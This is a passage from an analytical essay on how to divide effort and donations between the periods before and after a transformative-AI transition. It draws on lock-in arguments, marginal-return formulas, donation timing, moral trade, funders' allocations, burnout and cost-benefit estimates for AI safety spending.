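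A reader who works on company pledges thought Hazo overstated some of the delays. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expanding them now takes one or two years, and farmers can convert a barn quickly between flocks. The reader also noted that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than how it dies. A slower project can therefore still do more good overall if it does enough good each year.

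West gave an example in which the date of the transition determines which of two projects saves more animals. One saves four animals a year for as long as farming lasts, and the other saves five a year for ten years. If farming becomes irrelevant in twenty years, the first saves 80 animals and the second 50. If it becomes irrelevant in ten, the first saves 40 and the second still saves 50. Delaying tactics also look better when time is short. If a farm takes five years to build and farming has ten years left, a five-year delay does as much good as stopping the farm altogether.

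### Lock-in as a carrier of effects

Vaintrob and West made an exception for lock-in, in which a law, a set of values or a distribution of power becomes so stable that present choices persist into the later period. For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which keeps farming profitable even when demand falls. If AI systems enforced a law like that, factory farming might continue after people had stopped eating meat. Vaintrob and West knew of no project ready to prevent such outcomes, but thought people should look for one.

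In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader case that effects can last. He accepts that few past choices have had permanent effects, but thinks the causes of change may disappear. Rulers die, they can't fully control what the next generation believes, and new inventions or rival countries disrupt their plans. Advanced AI could remove each of these limits.

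A dominant government could, for example, train an AI system to uphold its constitution and give it control of robot police and soldiers. The government could store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still upheld the constitution. Rulers who never aged could stay in power indefinitely, and governments could design new minds to be loyal. If groups settled other stars and could easily defend them, the first division of space might also be permanent.

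This can happen gradually. A government that can secure its position for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

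He also denies that extinction is the only predictable way to affect the distant future. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If no species on Earth did so, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. The value of preventing extinction therefore depends partly on whether the civilization that replaced ours would be worse. If someone feels able to judge that, they can't consistently dismiss every comparison between two human futures as guesswork.

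MacAskill's mechanisms address the worry that present effects will fade better than the worry that they will cancel out. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that although immortality would certainly shape the future, it might make it better or worse. Immortal people might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes and grow wiser than anyone who has lived so far.

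Well-meant rules can go wrong in the same way. West's example is a declaration that forbids modifying the genes of living beings in ways that threaten their integrity. If it became permanent, it might stop anyone from altering farm animals to feel less pain. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill concedes that the case for his approach depends on finding good concrete actions, and he calls the ones he lists only potential actions for now.

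### High stakes and small chances

Some advocates reply that the stakes after the transition are so high that even a small chance of success justifies the effort. For example, teaching today's AI models to oppose factory farming may have almost no effect on later ones, but a future with factory farms could contain so many animals that the attempt is still worth making. Vaintrob and West reject this reasoning because such an effort could about as easily do harm. Its expected value is the stakes multiplied by the difference between the chance of a good effect and the chance of an equally large bad one. If both chances are one in a million, the expected value is zero, however high the stakes. They therefore consider a project aimed at the later period only if someone can give a concrete reason why it should help.

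This works as a complete answer only if the two chances are exactly equal. If the chance of a good effect is 1.01 in a million and the chance of a bad one is 1 in a million, the difference is one in 100 million, which will outweigh any benefit before the transition if enough value is at stake. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore can't treat an effect as worthless just because it is hard to predict. The advice is easier to defend as a rule of thumb for people who doubt that they can detect such small differences, particularly when the differences seem to favour projects they already like.

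### Two opposite rules from one split

Dividing value at the transition has thus led some people to judge present actions by their effects after it and others to ignore those effects. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* sets out both responses. Advocates who can't predict or influence what follows the transition should seek immediate results, such as humane slaughter equipment. Those who can should prepare for it, perhaps by heading off bans on cultivated meat or by encouraging AI developers to train their models to care about animals.

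The post's author leans towards preparing, and thinks that abolishing factory farming before the transition would matter far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years. The author still considers seeking immediate results reasonable for someone who is fairly confident that transformative AI will come soon but pessimistic about forecasting or shaping what follows.

People who agree on how to weight the two periods can still disagree about this. Suppose one campaign is worth 10 points before the transition and nothing after it, while another is worth nothing before it but could change the later period by 1,000 points, for better or worse. If the second campaign's chance of a lasting good effect is five percentage points higher than its chance of a lasting bad one, it is worth 50 points in expectation and is the better choice. If the chances are equal, its expected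 value is zero and the first campaign is better. The two campaigns tie when the gap is one percentage point.

That gap will vary between projects, so nobody has to judge them all by the same rule. An advocate could judge a cage-free pledge by the hens it helps in the next ten years, and a campaign against laws that support factory farming by what those laws might do once AI enforces them.

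## How weights and returns divide effort

How to divide a budget between the two periods depends on how much each period is worth and how much the next hour or dollar would change it. Weights measure only the first, so a weighting of 35 to 1 in favour of the later period doesn't by itself justify giving it 35 of every 36 spare hours.

In the discussion under Salamon's post, the 2022 commenter illustrated this with college fees, estimating that a top American college costs about $200,000 more than a state school over four years and is at least 10% better. Many people would be thrilled to cut existential risk from AI by 10% for that price, but nobody can. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume, $200,000 removes 0.0002% of it. The 10% improvement in college is 50,000 times as large. Even if college makes up only a hundredth of what a parent wants from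 the earlier period, the ratio is still 500. A parent who counts only their own family would need weights of at least 500 to 1 before a donation to AI safety was the better choice.

Estimates of what safety is worth to society also don't settle how much to spend on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that, to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year for ever. It contrasts such figures with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and concludes that the world invests far too little. That may well be true, but 87.5% is what complete protection would be worth, and how much to spend depends on how much protection the next billion dollars would buy.

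### The marginal rule

If another hour adds more to the weighted total when it goes to the later period than when it goes to the earlier one, a person should move an hour across. They should keep doing so until

a × (marginal effect on Ua) = b × (marginal effect on Ub),

or until one period has all the effort. What share each period ends up with depends on how quickly returns diminish. Let ea and eb be the effort that goes to the later and earlier periods, and let ka and kb measure how strongly each period responds to effort.

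With constant returns, an hour adds a·ka to the total if it goes to the later period and b·kb if it goes to the earlier one, however many hours each has already received. Here a and b are the periods' weights, and ka and kb measure how strongly each period responds to effort. All the effort should therefore go to the period with the larger product. If the later period has 35 times the weight but the earlier one responds 50 times as strongly, b·kb is larger by 50 to 35, so the earlier period should get all the effort.

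With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The marginal effect on the later period is ka/ea, so it halves each time effort doubles. Setting a·ka/ea equal to b·kb/eb gives the later period a share of

a·ka / (a·ka + b·kb).

In the same example, this is 35/(35 + 50), or about 41%.

With square-root returns, doubling the result takes four times the effort, and the marginal effect on the later period is ka/(2√ea). The ratio of the efforts is then the square of the ratio between a·ka and b·kb. A 2:1 advantage therefore leads to a 4:1 division of effort, with 80% going to the favoured period.

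These are all cases of one formula. If results grow with effort raised to a power p, the ratio of the efforts is the ratio of a·ka to b·kb, raised to the power 1/(1 − p). The logarithmic case corresponds to p = 0. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that p is 0.3 for AI safety research, so doubling a year's spending would speed up progress by 23%. The table gives the later period's share for an advantage of 2:1 and for the example above.

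| Returns to effort | Later period's share at 2:1 | Later period's share at 35:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 67% | 41% |
| Power of 0.3 | 73% | 38% |
| Square root (0.5) | 80% | 33% |
| Power of 0.9 | 99.9% | 3% |
| Constant | 100% | 0% |

Two people who agree on the weights and on responsiveness can still divide their effort very differently if they disagree about how fast good opportunities run out.

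The rule can mislead when returns rise before they fall. Suppose a safety project achieves nothing until it has ten researchers. If it has five, adding a sixth appears worthless, and following the rule would mean ending the project, even if a team of ten would be the best use of the researchers' time. In such cases, a person has to compare whole plans.

### One donor and the whole world

A society that puts a tenth of its income into one problem will exhaust the best projects, but a single donor hardly changes how many are left. Suppose the world spends $10 billion, with $1 billion going to the later period, and returns are logarithmic with the same 35:50 advantage. The later period should ideally get 41% of the spending but gets only 10%, so another dollar does about six times as much good there as in the earlier period. A gift of $10,000 changes that ratio by about one part in 100,000,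 so the donor should give all of it to the later period.

The ideal share of 41% for the later period applies to the world's money as a whole, so the donor should not split their own giving to match it. To move the world towards that share, the donor should give everything to whichever period has too little. If the world's share for the later period rose above 41%, the donor should give everything to the earlier period, even though their values had not changed.

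Coefficient Giving, which plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains why the organization divides its money between several causes, but adds that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one.

A person's own life is different, because much of it has steeply diminishing returns and nobody else can make up for what they neglect. The first hour of an evening with their child matters more than the fifth, and a stranger can't take their place. Someone might reasonably give all their donations to AI safety and still spend most evenings at home.

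In a career, returns to effort can also increase. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out to Salamon that some people might be good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. He thought, without much confidence, that such a person should perhaps work the longer hours and risk burning out, especially if many more people will join the field later and make each person's work less valuable.

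Salamon answered that someone who barely gets the job adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, so the jump at the hiring bar is smaller than it looks. She also doubted that present labour was worth so much more than future labour. In 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the field, but thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

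### Spending before the transition

Shlegeris's point about future labour raises the question of timing. Effort for the later period has to come before T, or at least before the transition is complete, and nobody knows how long that leaves. A donor who holds some money back this year can respond to what people learn next year, but may wait until the money no longer helps.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an early model and recommended spending no more than 5% of the available money a year, even if AGI was likely to come soon. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model supports a higher rate. It treats everyone who funds AI safety as one funder, who can invest money, pay for research or buy influence over how companies develop AI. As research and influence increase, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Influence fades,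 with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders actually spend at most 3%. If the median date for AGI was 2030 and AGI was hard to make safe, the best average spending rate for the rest of the decade was about 35% a year. With a median date of 2050 and the same difficulty, it was about 5%. When a problem is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing, so a funder with decades available does better to save until they can pay for enough preparation to reach the point where adding more makes a large difference. When the problem was easy, the best rate varied less, from about 25% with the 2030 date to 15% with the 2050 date.

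The recommendation is less precise than these figures make it look. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the $32.3 billion he counted as effective altruist wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In most cases, the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital untouched.

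*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a post from May 2026, offers a simpler method for a donor who has already set money aside. A donor who knew that money would stop mattering in five years would give 20% of it each year, or 10% if the date were ten years away. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely plans half the money around each, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. If the early date is right, a quarter of the money is left over. With a spread of dates around a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20% in the first year and less each later year, recalculating whenever forecasts change.

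The method leaves out investment returns. One reader thought funds that bet on AI might earn 50% to 100% a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. The donor replied that several exceptional years are no reason to expect more, since other investors have seen the same results and prices already reflect them.

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson extend the case for waiting in Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They argue that donors don't have to spend everything before AGI arrives. A large donor who invests in AI might multiply their money ten to a hundred times, and could then hire any number of AI researchers during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving money away well may require years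 of practical experience that AI can't speed up.

A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might spend 5% of their budget by the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, put the figure at 30% to 50%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. A billion dollars might be half of what philanthropists give this year, but if everyone's money grows tenfold, it becomes $10 billion in a pool of perhaps a trillion a year, or 1%. New organizations also need time to learn what works and earn trust. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that by the time of an intelligence explosion, people will be dead, will already have lost control, or will be succeeding and have plenty of money.

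Carol N's argument about shares is persuasive for donors who want to fund the same projects as everyone else. It is weaker if AI labour makes many more good projects possible, because returns would then diminish more slowly. In either case, MacAskill and Davidson still accept a deadline, but they place it at the end of the transition rather than the beginning.

Companies that build AI face the same choice with computing power. In the main scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Giving safety research a constant share of compute, the largest the model's budget allows, lowers it to about 58%. A company can lower it much further, with the same loss to customers, by starting with a large share and reducing it over time. Early on, a large share takes less compute than it would later, the AI systems kept from customers are weaker,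 and what the company learns protects nearly the whole period of rapid progress.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes two disadvantages of early effort. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge about today's models may not apply to later ones. Ord (2014) described a similar tension between kinds of work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Setting a field's direction and helping it grow are most valuable early, while work that depends on the details of a future technology is more valuable once people can see what that technology will be.

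Short timelines speed up spending on the earlier period as well. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* advises funders of present needs to spend somewhat faster and, like the animal charities, to put more into projects that help quickly, such as pain relief. Buying quick relief makes sense for a funder whose budget can be spent only on present needs, though one reader thought it close to parody for a funder to expect AGI soon and respond this way instead of preparing for it.

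### Trade between people with different weights

So far each person has worked for whatever they value. The 2022 commenter, who wanted room for people with different weights, thought that a community of such people could also "extract gains from trade".

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) generalizes this idea. Moral trade is trade that people's different moral views make possible. In the main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he considers the diet a small sacrifice for several hundred dollars a year in aid. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, but for different reasons.

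The same can work across the transition. Alice cares about the later period, and in a year she can produce either 1 unit of value in that period or 4 in the earlier one. Bob cares about the earlier period, and in a year he can produce either 3 units in the later period or 2 in the earlier one.

| | Later units | Earlier units |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on their own priority | 1 | 2 |
| They swap tasks | 3 | 4 |
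| Both work for the later period | 4 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob swap, Alice gets three later units instead of one, and Bob gets four earlier units instead of two. Since both totals rise, anyone who gives either period any weight should approve. Alice would get more if Bob adopted her values and they both worked for the later period. But if she tries to persuade him and fails, he will go back to his own priority and she will get only one unit.

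A deal can help both Alice and Bob even if Bob is no better than Alice at anything. Suppose he could produce only 0.9 later units or 0.6 earlier ones. A full swap would leave Alice with a tenth of a later unit less than she could produce herself. But if Bob works for the later period all year and Alice spends a fifth of her year on the earlier one, they produce 1.7 later units and 0.8 earlier ones, compared with 1 and 0.6 without a deal. This works because Bob gives up only two-thirds of an earlier unit to produce one later unit, while Alice gives up four.

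*Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes a similar pair. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning but cares most about farm animals, while Bettina, an economist and former animal activist, has come to think AI matters far more. Each would probably do better work for the other's cause. *kaseyshibayama's Shortform* applies the idea to people who disagree about when the decisive years for AI will come. An experienced researcher expects them in two or three decades and spends her time building up the field. A beginner thinks they have already started and takes whatever job is useful now. Each could carry out the other's plan better. Their different beliefs are enough for a trade, even if they have the same values.

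Such swaps seem to be rare. The most obvious reason is that people's skills tend to match their values, since people who care about AI often study it. Alice and Bob are unusual in having talents that don't match their values. Motivation is another obstacle, because a person who thinks their work matters little may do it badly, and research is hard to do well on instructions alone.

Trust is a bigger problem, and Ord distinguishes two kinds. Alice needs factual trust that Bob is doing what he promised, which is hard to check when the work is research. She also needs counterfactual trust that he wouldn't have done it anyway, which is difficult even if Bob is honest, because he may not know what he would have done. High pay makes counterfactual trust harder still. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, puts starting pay for some technical AI safety jobs at around $1 million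 a year, including equity. If Bob takes one of those jobs, Alice may wonder whether he would have taken it without her promise.

Ord thinks trades work best when they are short and the partners know each other. In the American election of 2000, voters used websites to swap votes for Al Gore and Ralph Nader between states, and had to trust each other only until both had voted. A career swap could last for decades, and comparative advantage can change in that time. Readers of *Comparative advantage in the talent market* noted that someone who takes a job because the field is short of people may see better candidates arrive a few years later, when changing back is hard. Swapping a year's donations avoids most of these problems. So does a side payment, in which a donor who cares about animals gives to Bettina's cause in return for her staying in animal work.

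The transition rules out some deals. Bob might offer to fund AI safety now if Alice promises to repay him afterwards by funding help for the poor. But if the transition goes badly, nobody will be left to repay him, and if it goes very well, the poor may no longer need the money. Bob should therefore ask Alice to fund that help before T.

Trades can also tempt people to behave worse. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. A researcher could exaggerate their indifference to AI risk to get better terms. A deal that suits both partners may harm someone else or seem wrong to people with a third moral view. Ord doubts that this would happen often enough to cancel the gains, but he doesn't try to measure them.

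### How funders divide their money

A foundation that cares about several things faces the same problem internally. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has practised what it calls worldview diversification since 2016. It now divides its money among four worldviews, which prioritize present human health and well-being, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals.

One of Coefficient Giving's arguments for dividing money among worldviews is diminishing returns. Each worldview has only so many excellent projects, so a funder that put everything into one would eventually pay for weak projects there and leave strong ones elsewhere without money. Its main argument is that it doubts the worldviews share any scale on which to compare them. If they don't, nobody can state the ratio of a to b or apply the marginal rule between them. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money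 largely by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving applies the rule quite strictly. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), published in July, announced that it had raised this to $1 billion. It had halved the good that a dollar must do to qualify for a grant, and would now pay $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. It wanted its standard to match GiveWell's, because if the two differed, moving money to the funder with the higher standard would do more good at no extra cost.

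According to GiveWell, the original sum was a little over a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026, so the extra $825 million is about half of that expected total. GiveWell itself granted $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026).

Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending its health budget sooner was that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its main donors and from others. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. If later donors will fund the best projects anyway, a funder with cash now does more good by spending sooner and helping charities grow. Coefficient Giving also said that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world rich enough to need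 less aid, which is another reason to spend a fixed health budget quickly. It did not say that it had come to care more about people alive today.

GiveWell got so much of the increase partly because Coefficient Giving thinks returns diminish more slowly there than in its other health projects. Under the power formula, a funder that halves the marginal return it requires should spend twice as much on a programme with logarithmic returns and four times as much on one with square-root returns. A bigger budget can therefore change each programme's share even if the weights stay the same.

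The surge extended well beyond GiveWell. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced faster spending across its health and well-being portfolio in 2026 and 2027, and grants ranging from $200,000 to more than $50 million to start or expand specialized funds. It described the increase as temporary and warned that the expected money depends on very volatile assets. Coefficient Giving was also rapidly expanding its work on transformative AI, so these announcements don't show that its overall division of effort has moved towards the earlier period.

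MacAskill proposed in 2025 that the effective altruism movement make the transition to a world with AGI "a major focus (but far from the only focus)". This would cover AI safety and also newer problems, including the welfare of AI systems, the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the governance of space. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on these newer problems, rising to 30% or more, while others continue with global health, animals, AI safety and pandemics.

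*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* bases these percentages on what one more person would add to each field, without deriving them from a model. AI safety already has training programmes and high salaries, so another researcher there may add less than one of the first people to work seriously on AI-enabled coups. MacAskill argues that the movement shouldn't switch at once, because the newer fields have few organizations that can employ people. He thinks most of those interested should keep their present careers and prepare to move later. He also sees a reasonable chance that AI won't surpass humans within ten years, and treats his own focus as a plan for the next five. He acknowledges that people who think an AI takeover is very likely may reject his division, because for them almost nothing matters as much as preventing it.

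## Whether work for one period also serves the other

Some effort helps both periods. A good night's sleep is pleasant and may keep a researcher useful for years, and research that prevents an AI catastrophe also keeps today's children alive. If such overlaps were large enough, nobody would have to divide their effort between them. In the 2022 discussion, Salamon argued that ordinary life often serves the later period. Bensinger argued that work on AI risk serves ordinary goals, and either claim could be true without the other.

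### What ordinary life does for the later period

Salamon advised against burnout on the grounds that nobody knows how long the AI emergency will last or has a good understanding of how to end it. The uncertain duration matters because some kinds of neglect do harm sooner than others. Lost sleep slows a person down the next day, but a neglected friendship may not suffer for months.

Salamon said that her advice depended more on how poorly people understand what will help than on when transformative AI arrives. Without that understanding, people may trade a broad ability that would have helped for a narrow one that turns out to be useless. She thought that even over five years, many people who were exhausting themselves on one plan might contribute as much by building general capacities.

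Her list includes rest, but also engineering skill, deep scientific knowledge, honesty under pressure, trust in one another's word and practice in finishing group projects, such as a film or an experiment in running a city. All of these would be part of the state of the world when the later period begins.

The less a group knows about which skills will matter, the more it gains from learning a variety of them. Suppose ten skills are equally likely to be the one AI safety needs most, and ten people each have time to learn one. If they all learn the same skill, there is a 10% chance that the group will have the one it needs, whereas if each learns a different skill, the group is certain to have it. But if they are already 95% sure which skill matters, several experts in that skill will probably be worth more than one beginner in each.

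Ord made a similar case in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of labour. He compared people who plan far ahead to the nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or somebody else would have done it anyway. Money, influence and earning potential are less affected by this problem, since people can redirect them as they learn more.

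When Ord wrote that, a survey of experts had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, 26 years away. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, his median for transformative AI was 2038, 12 years away, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With less time left, general skills have fewer years to be useful, and people can see somewhat better what would help.

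Ord still thinks slow projects are worth some effort. He once believed it was too late to write another book about existential risk, since a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He now gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book has about a four-in-five chance of being in time. He says the same of doctorates, new organizations and new fields of research. Most of his examples are long investments in work on AI, however, so they support slow work on AI more than they support hobbies.

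### An hour on a hobby or an hour on AI risk

Salamon wanted people to have hobbies too. In 2008 she hoped that the people who came to care about AI risk would make films, study many sciences and watch for clues that a specialist would miss. By 2022 funding for AI safety had matched her highest hopes, but people's interests were less varied than she had hoped.

The commenter steven0461 replied that people were probably less varied than Salamon had hoped because they thought the drawbacks of variety outweighed its benefits. If she disagreed, steven0461 wanted her to explain how an hour of Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction does more good than another hour of thinking about AI risk. Salamon did not answer this directly.

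Rest is one such path. By the marginal rule, the hobby only has to be worth more than the hour of work it replaces, and the fiftieth hour of a working week may produce very little. But this justifies anything restful, so it gives no reason to prefer Egyptology to television. Breadth is another path, as in the example of the ten skills, but only for hobbies that teach something useful that few colleagues know.

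Ben Pace, another reader, doubted that daily life builds much capacity. In his view, much of it, such as watching YouTube or texting friends, makes people happy for the moment or raises their standing in their social group. He thought Salamon had shown the value of learning and making things, but these take up a small part of most people's free time.

The evidence that people lose something by giving up hobbies is thin. When a reader asked how many cases she knew of, Salamon easily recalled five people who had told her unprompted that they had lost serious hobbies or interests through AI safety or effective altruism, and she suspected the same of about twenty more. Another reader wondered whether people in this field were prone to depression anyway and would have neglected themselves in any job. Even if concern about AI was the cause, these stories don't show that the people became worse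 at their work.

### Sixty hours a week

Shlegeris's suggestion that some people should work 60-hour weeks and risk burning out depends on how fast the value of labour falls as more people join the field. Suppose one person works 35 hours a week for ten years, while another works 60 hours a week for two years and then leaves for good. The table shows weekly hours multiplied by years, with each later year counting for less.

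| Fall in the value of labour each year | 35 hours for ten years | 60 hours for two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 120 |
| 10% | 228 | 114 |
| 50% | 70 | 90 |

The two plans are equally good if the value of labour falls by about 35% a year. Salamon thought it was falling much more slowly. The field was growing, but not extremely fast, and a new recruit could expect to gain enough productivity in two years to roughly offset that growth. Employers would also want some experienced staff by then.

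She agreed that 60 hours would probably produce more if only one engineering project mattered and each person's contribution would last a year or two. But no single project dominated AI safety, and existing projects had too few managers, so another person might add little. Someone who didn't meet the hiring bar could find another way to be useful.

She also thought that researchers were still confused about the problem, so the field needed people who would notice when a task had stopped making sense and turn back even if it embarrassed them. Apart from short sprints, she expected more of this from people who averaged 35 hours a week than from those who averaged 60. She accepted that people could try the longer week to see how it suited them, and that willingness to do dull work on someone else's project is valuable. Shlegeris said he agreed with a good part of this.

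Other readers questioned whether hours were the main problem. Pace thought the burnout he had seen came from bad working conditions, or from people never getting the support they had expected. Shorter hours alone would not fix either. Another reader suggested trying several jobs to find one a person can do for 60 hours a week, which seems wiser than staying in a job until it becomes unbearable.

Overwork may also distort judgement, because people who push hard towards a goal have less time to question it and a stronger motive to interpret the evidence in its favour. This matters more for work on the later period, where it is harder to tell whether the work helps. For example, safety research can speed up AI development, and a badly designed law can make things worse.

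Suppose that every hour of work either helps or does an equal amount of harm. A researcher who works 35 hours a week and chooses helpful work 60% of the time does 21 helpful hours and 14 harmful ones, a net gain of 7. If working 60 hours lowers the 60% to 55%, the net gain falls to 6. For a malaria worker whose percentage drops from 95% to 90% with the same increase in hours, the net gain still rises, from 31.5 to 48. These percentages are invented, and some people could use the extra hours to check their plans. But when nobody is sure which work helps, a small loss of judgement can cancel a large increase in effort.

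### Suspicious convergence

Salamon's conclusion is convenient for anyone who wants time off, which is a reason to examine it carefully. Effective altruists use the term "suspicious convergence" when someone claims that the best option for one goal is also the best for a very different one. If a person has twenty ways to spend a month, and each option's value for one period is unrelated to its value for the other, the best option for one period has a 1-in-20 chance of also being the best for the other.

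In practice the values are related, since good health helps with nearly everything, but the best options tend to differ. For example, the holiday a researcher's children would enjoy most is unlikely to be the one that would help the research most.

An activity that is best for one period and fairly good for the other is much less surprising than one that is best for both. Salamon's argument needs only the weaker claim if its purpose is to reassure people that living a normal life doesn't waste their efforts on AI. It needs the stronger claim if people are to treat their existing habits as the best available plan for the later period.

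One way to check is to identify which feature of ordinary life produces the benefit, and then look for activities that have more of it. If friendships help because people who trust each other will handle a crisis better, a researcher should spend more evenings with colleagues and fewer with old school friends. Someone who accepts the argument and finds that it recommends exactly the week they had already planned has probably been looking for an excuse. The conclusion may still be true, but their confidence in it is poor evidence.

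The same warning applies to people who already work on AI risk and believe their job is also the best thing they could do for their families.

### College fees and the risk of extinction

The commenter who compared $200,000 in college fees with the same sum spent on AI risk was replying to Bensinger. Bensinger had told parents to save for college, but also to look for ways to reduce the chance that AI kills their children first.

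Bensinger was right that a family has an enormous stake in surviving the transition, and the commenter was right that one family can do very little about it. The family's stake and its influence are different quantities, and they are connected because safety from AI is a public good, which everyone benefits from whether or not they contributed to it.

Suppose, for illustration, that $200,000 spent on AI safety cuts everyone's risk of death by one in a hundred million. This reduction is five times what Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply, and a tenth of what those figures would imply if the risk of catastrophe were 5%.

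Economists compare this benefit with its cost using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million. The last column of the table applies this figure to everyone, although people in poorer countries can pay much less.

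| Who benefits from the $200,000 | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A family of four | 0.00000004 | 47 cents |
| 330 million Americans | 3.3 | $39 million |
| 8 billion people | 80 | $944 million |

If the family counts only its own members, it pays $200,000 for a reduction in risk worth 47 cents. To be worth the money, the donation would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, more than 400,000 times the reduction in the example. So the commenter was right to doubt that donating to AI safety is a good way for parents to protect their own children.

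The result changes if families act together. Suppose a million families each pay $200,000 and returns don't diminish. The risk then falls by one percentage point, and each family of four gains 0.04 expected lives, worth $472,000. All are better off than if nobody had paid. But any one family could drop out, keep its $200,000 and lose only 47 cents' worth of safety.

A parent who cares even slightly about strangers might still donate alone. On the same figures, saving 80 strangers' lives would justify the cost for someone who values a family member up to about 4,700 times as much as a stranger. Bednets, at $4,000 per life saved, would justify their cost up to a ratio of about 2,950. Most parents who can afford college pay for it anyway, so they either care less about strangers than these ratios imply or don't think they owe them so much. In either case, such a parent's reason to donate would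 be concern for other people's children.

### What governments can buy for people alive today

A government can make everyone pay, which solves the problem of families who drop out. Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters if it applies the cost-benefit test it uses for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the three dangers to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

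They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
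- If the whole benefit comes ten years after the spending, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. With less severe assumptions (a 0.5-point fall in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), its benefits to Americans are about twenty times its cost.

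The weakest part is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but don't derive. If the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points, it would fail the strictest version of the test. Most of the money would go on pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion would go on AI. On the same strict assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply a reduction of up to one in 10,000, if returns don't diminish.

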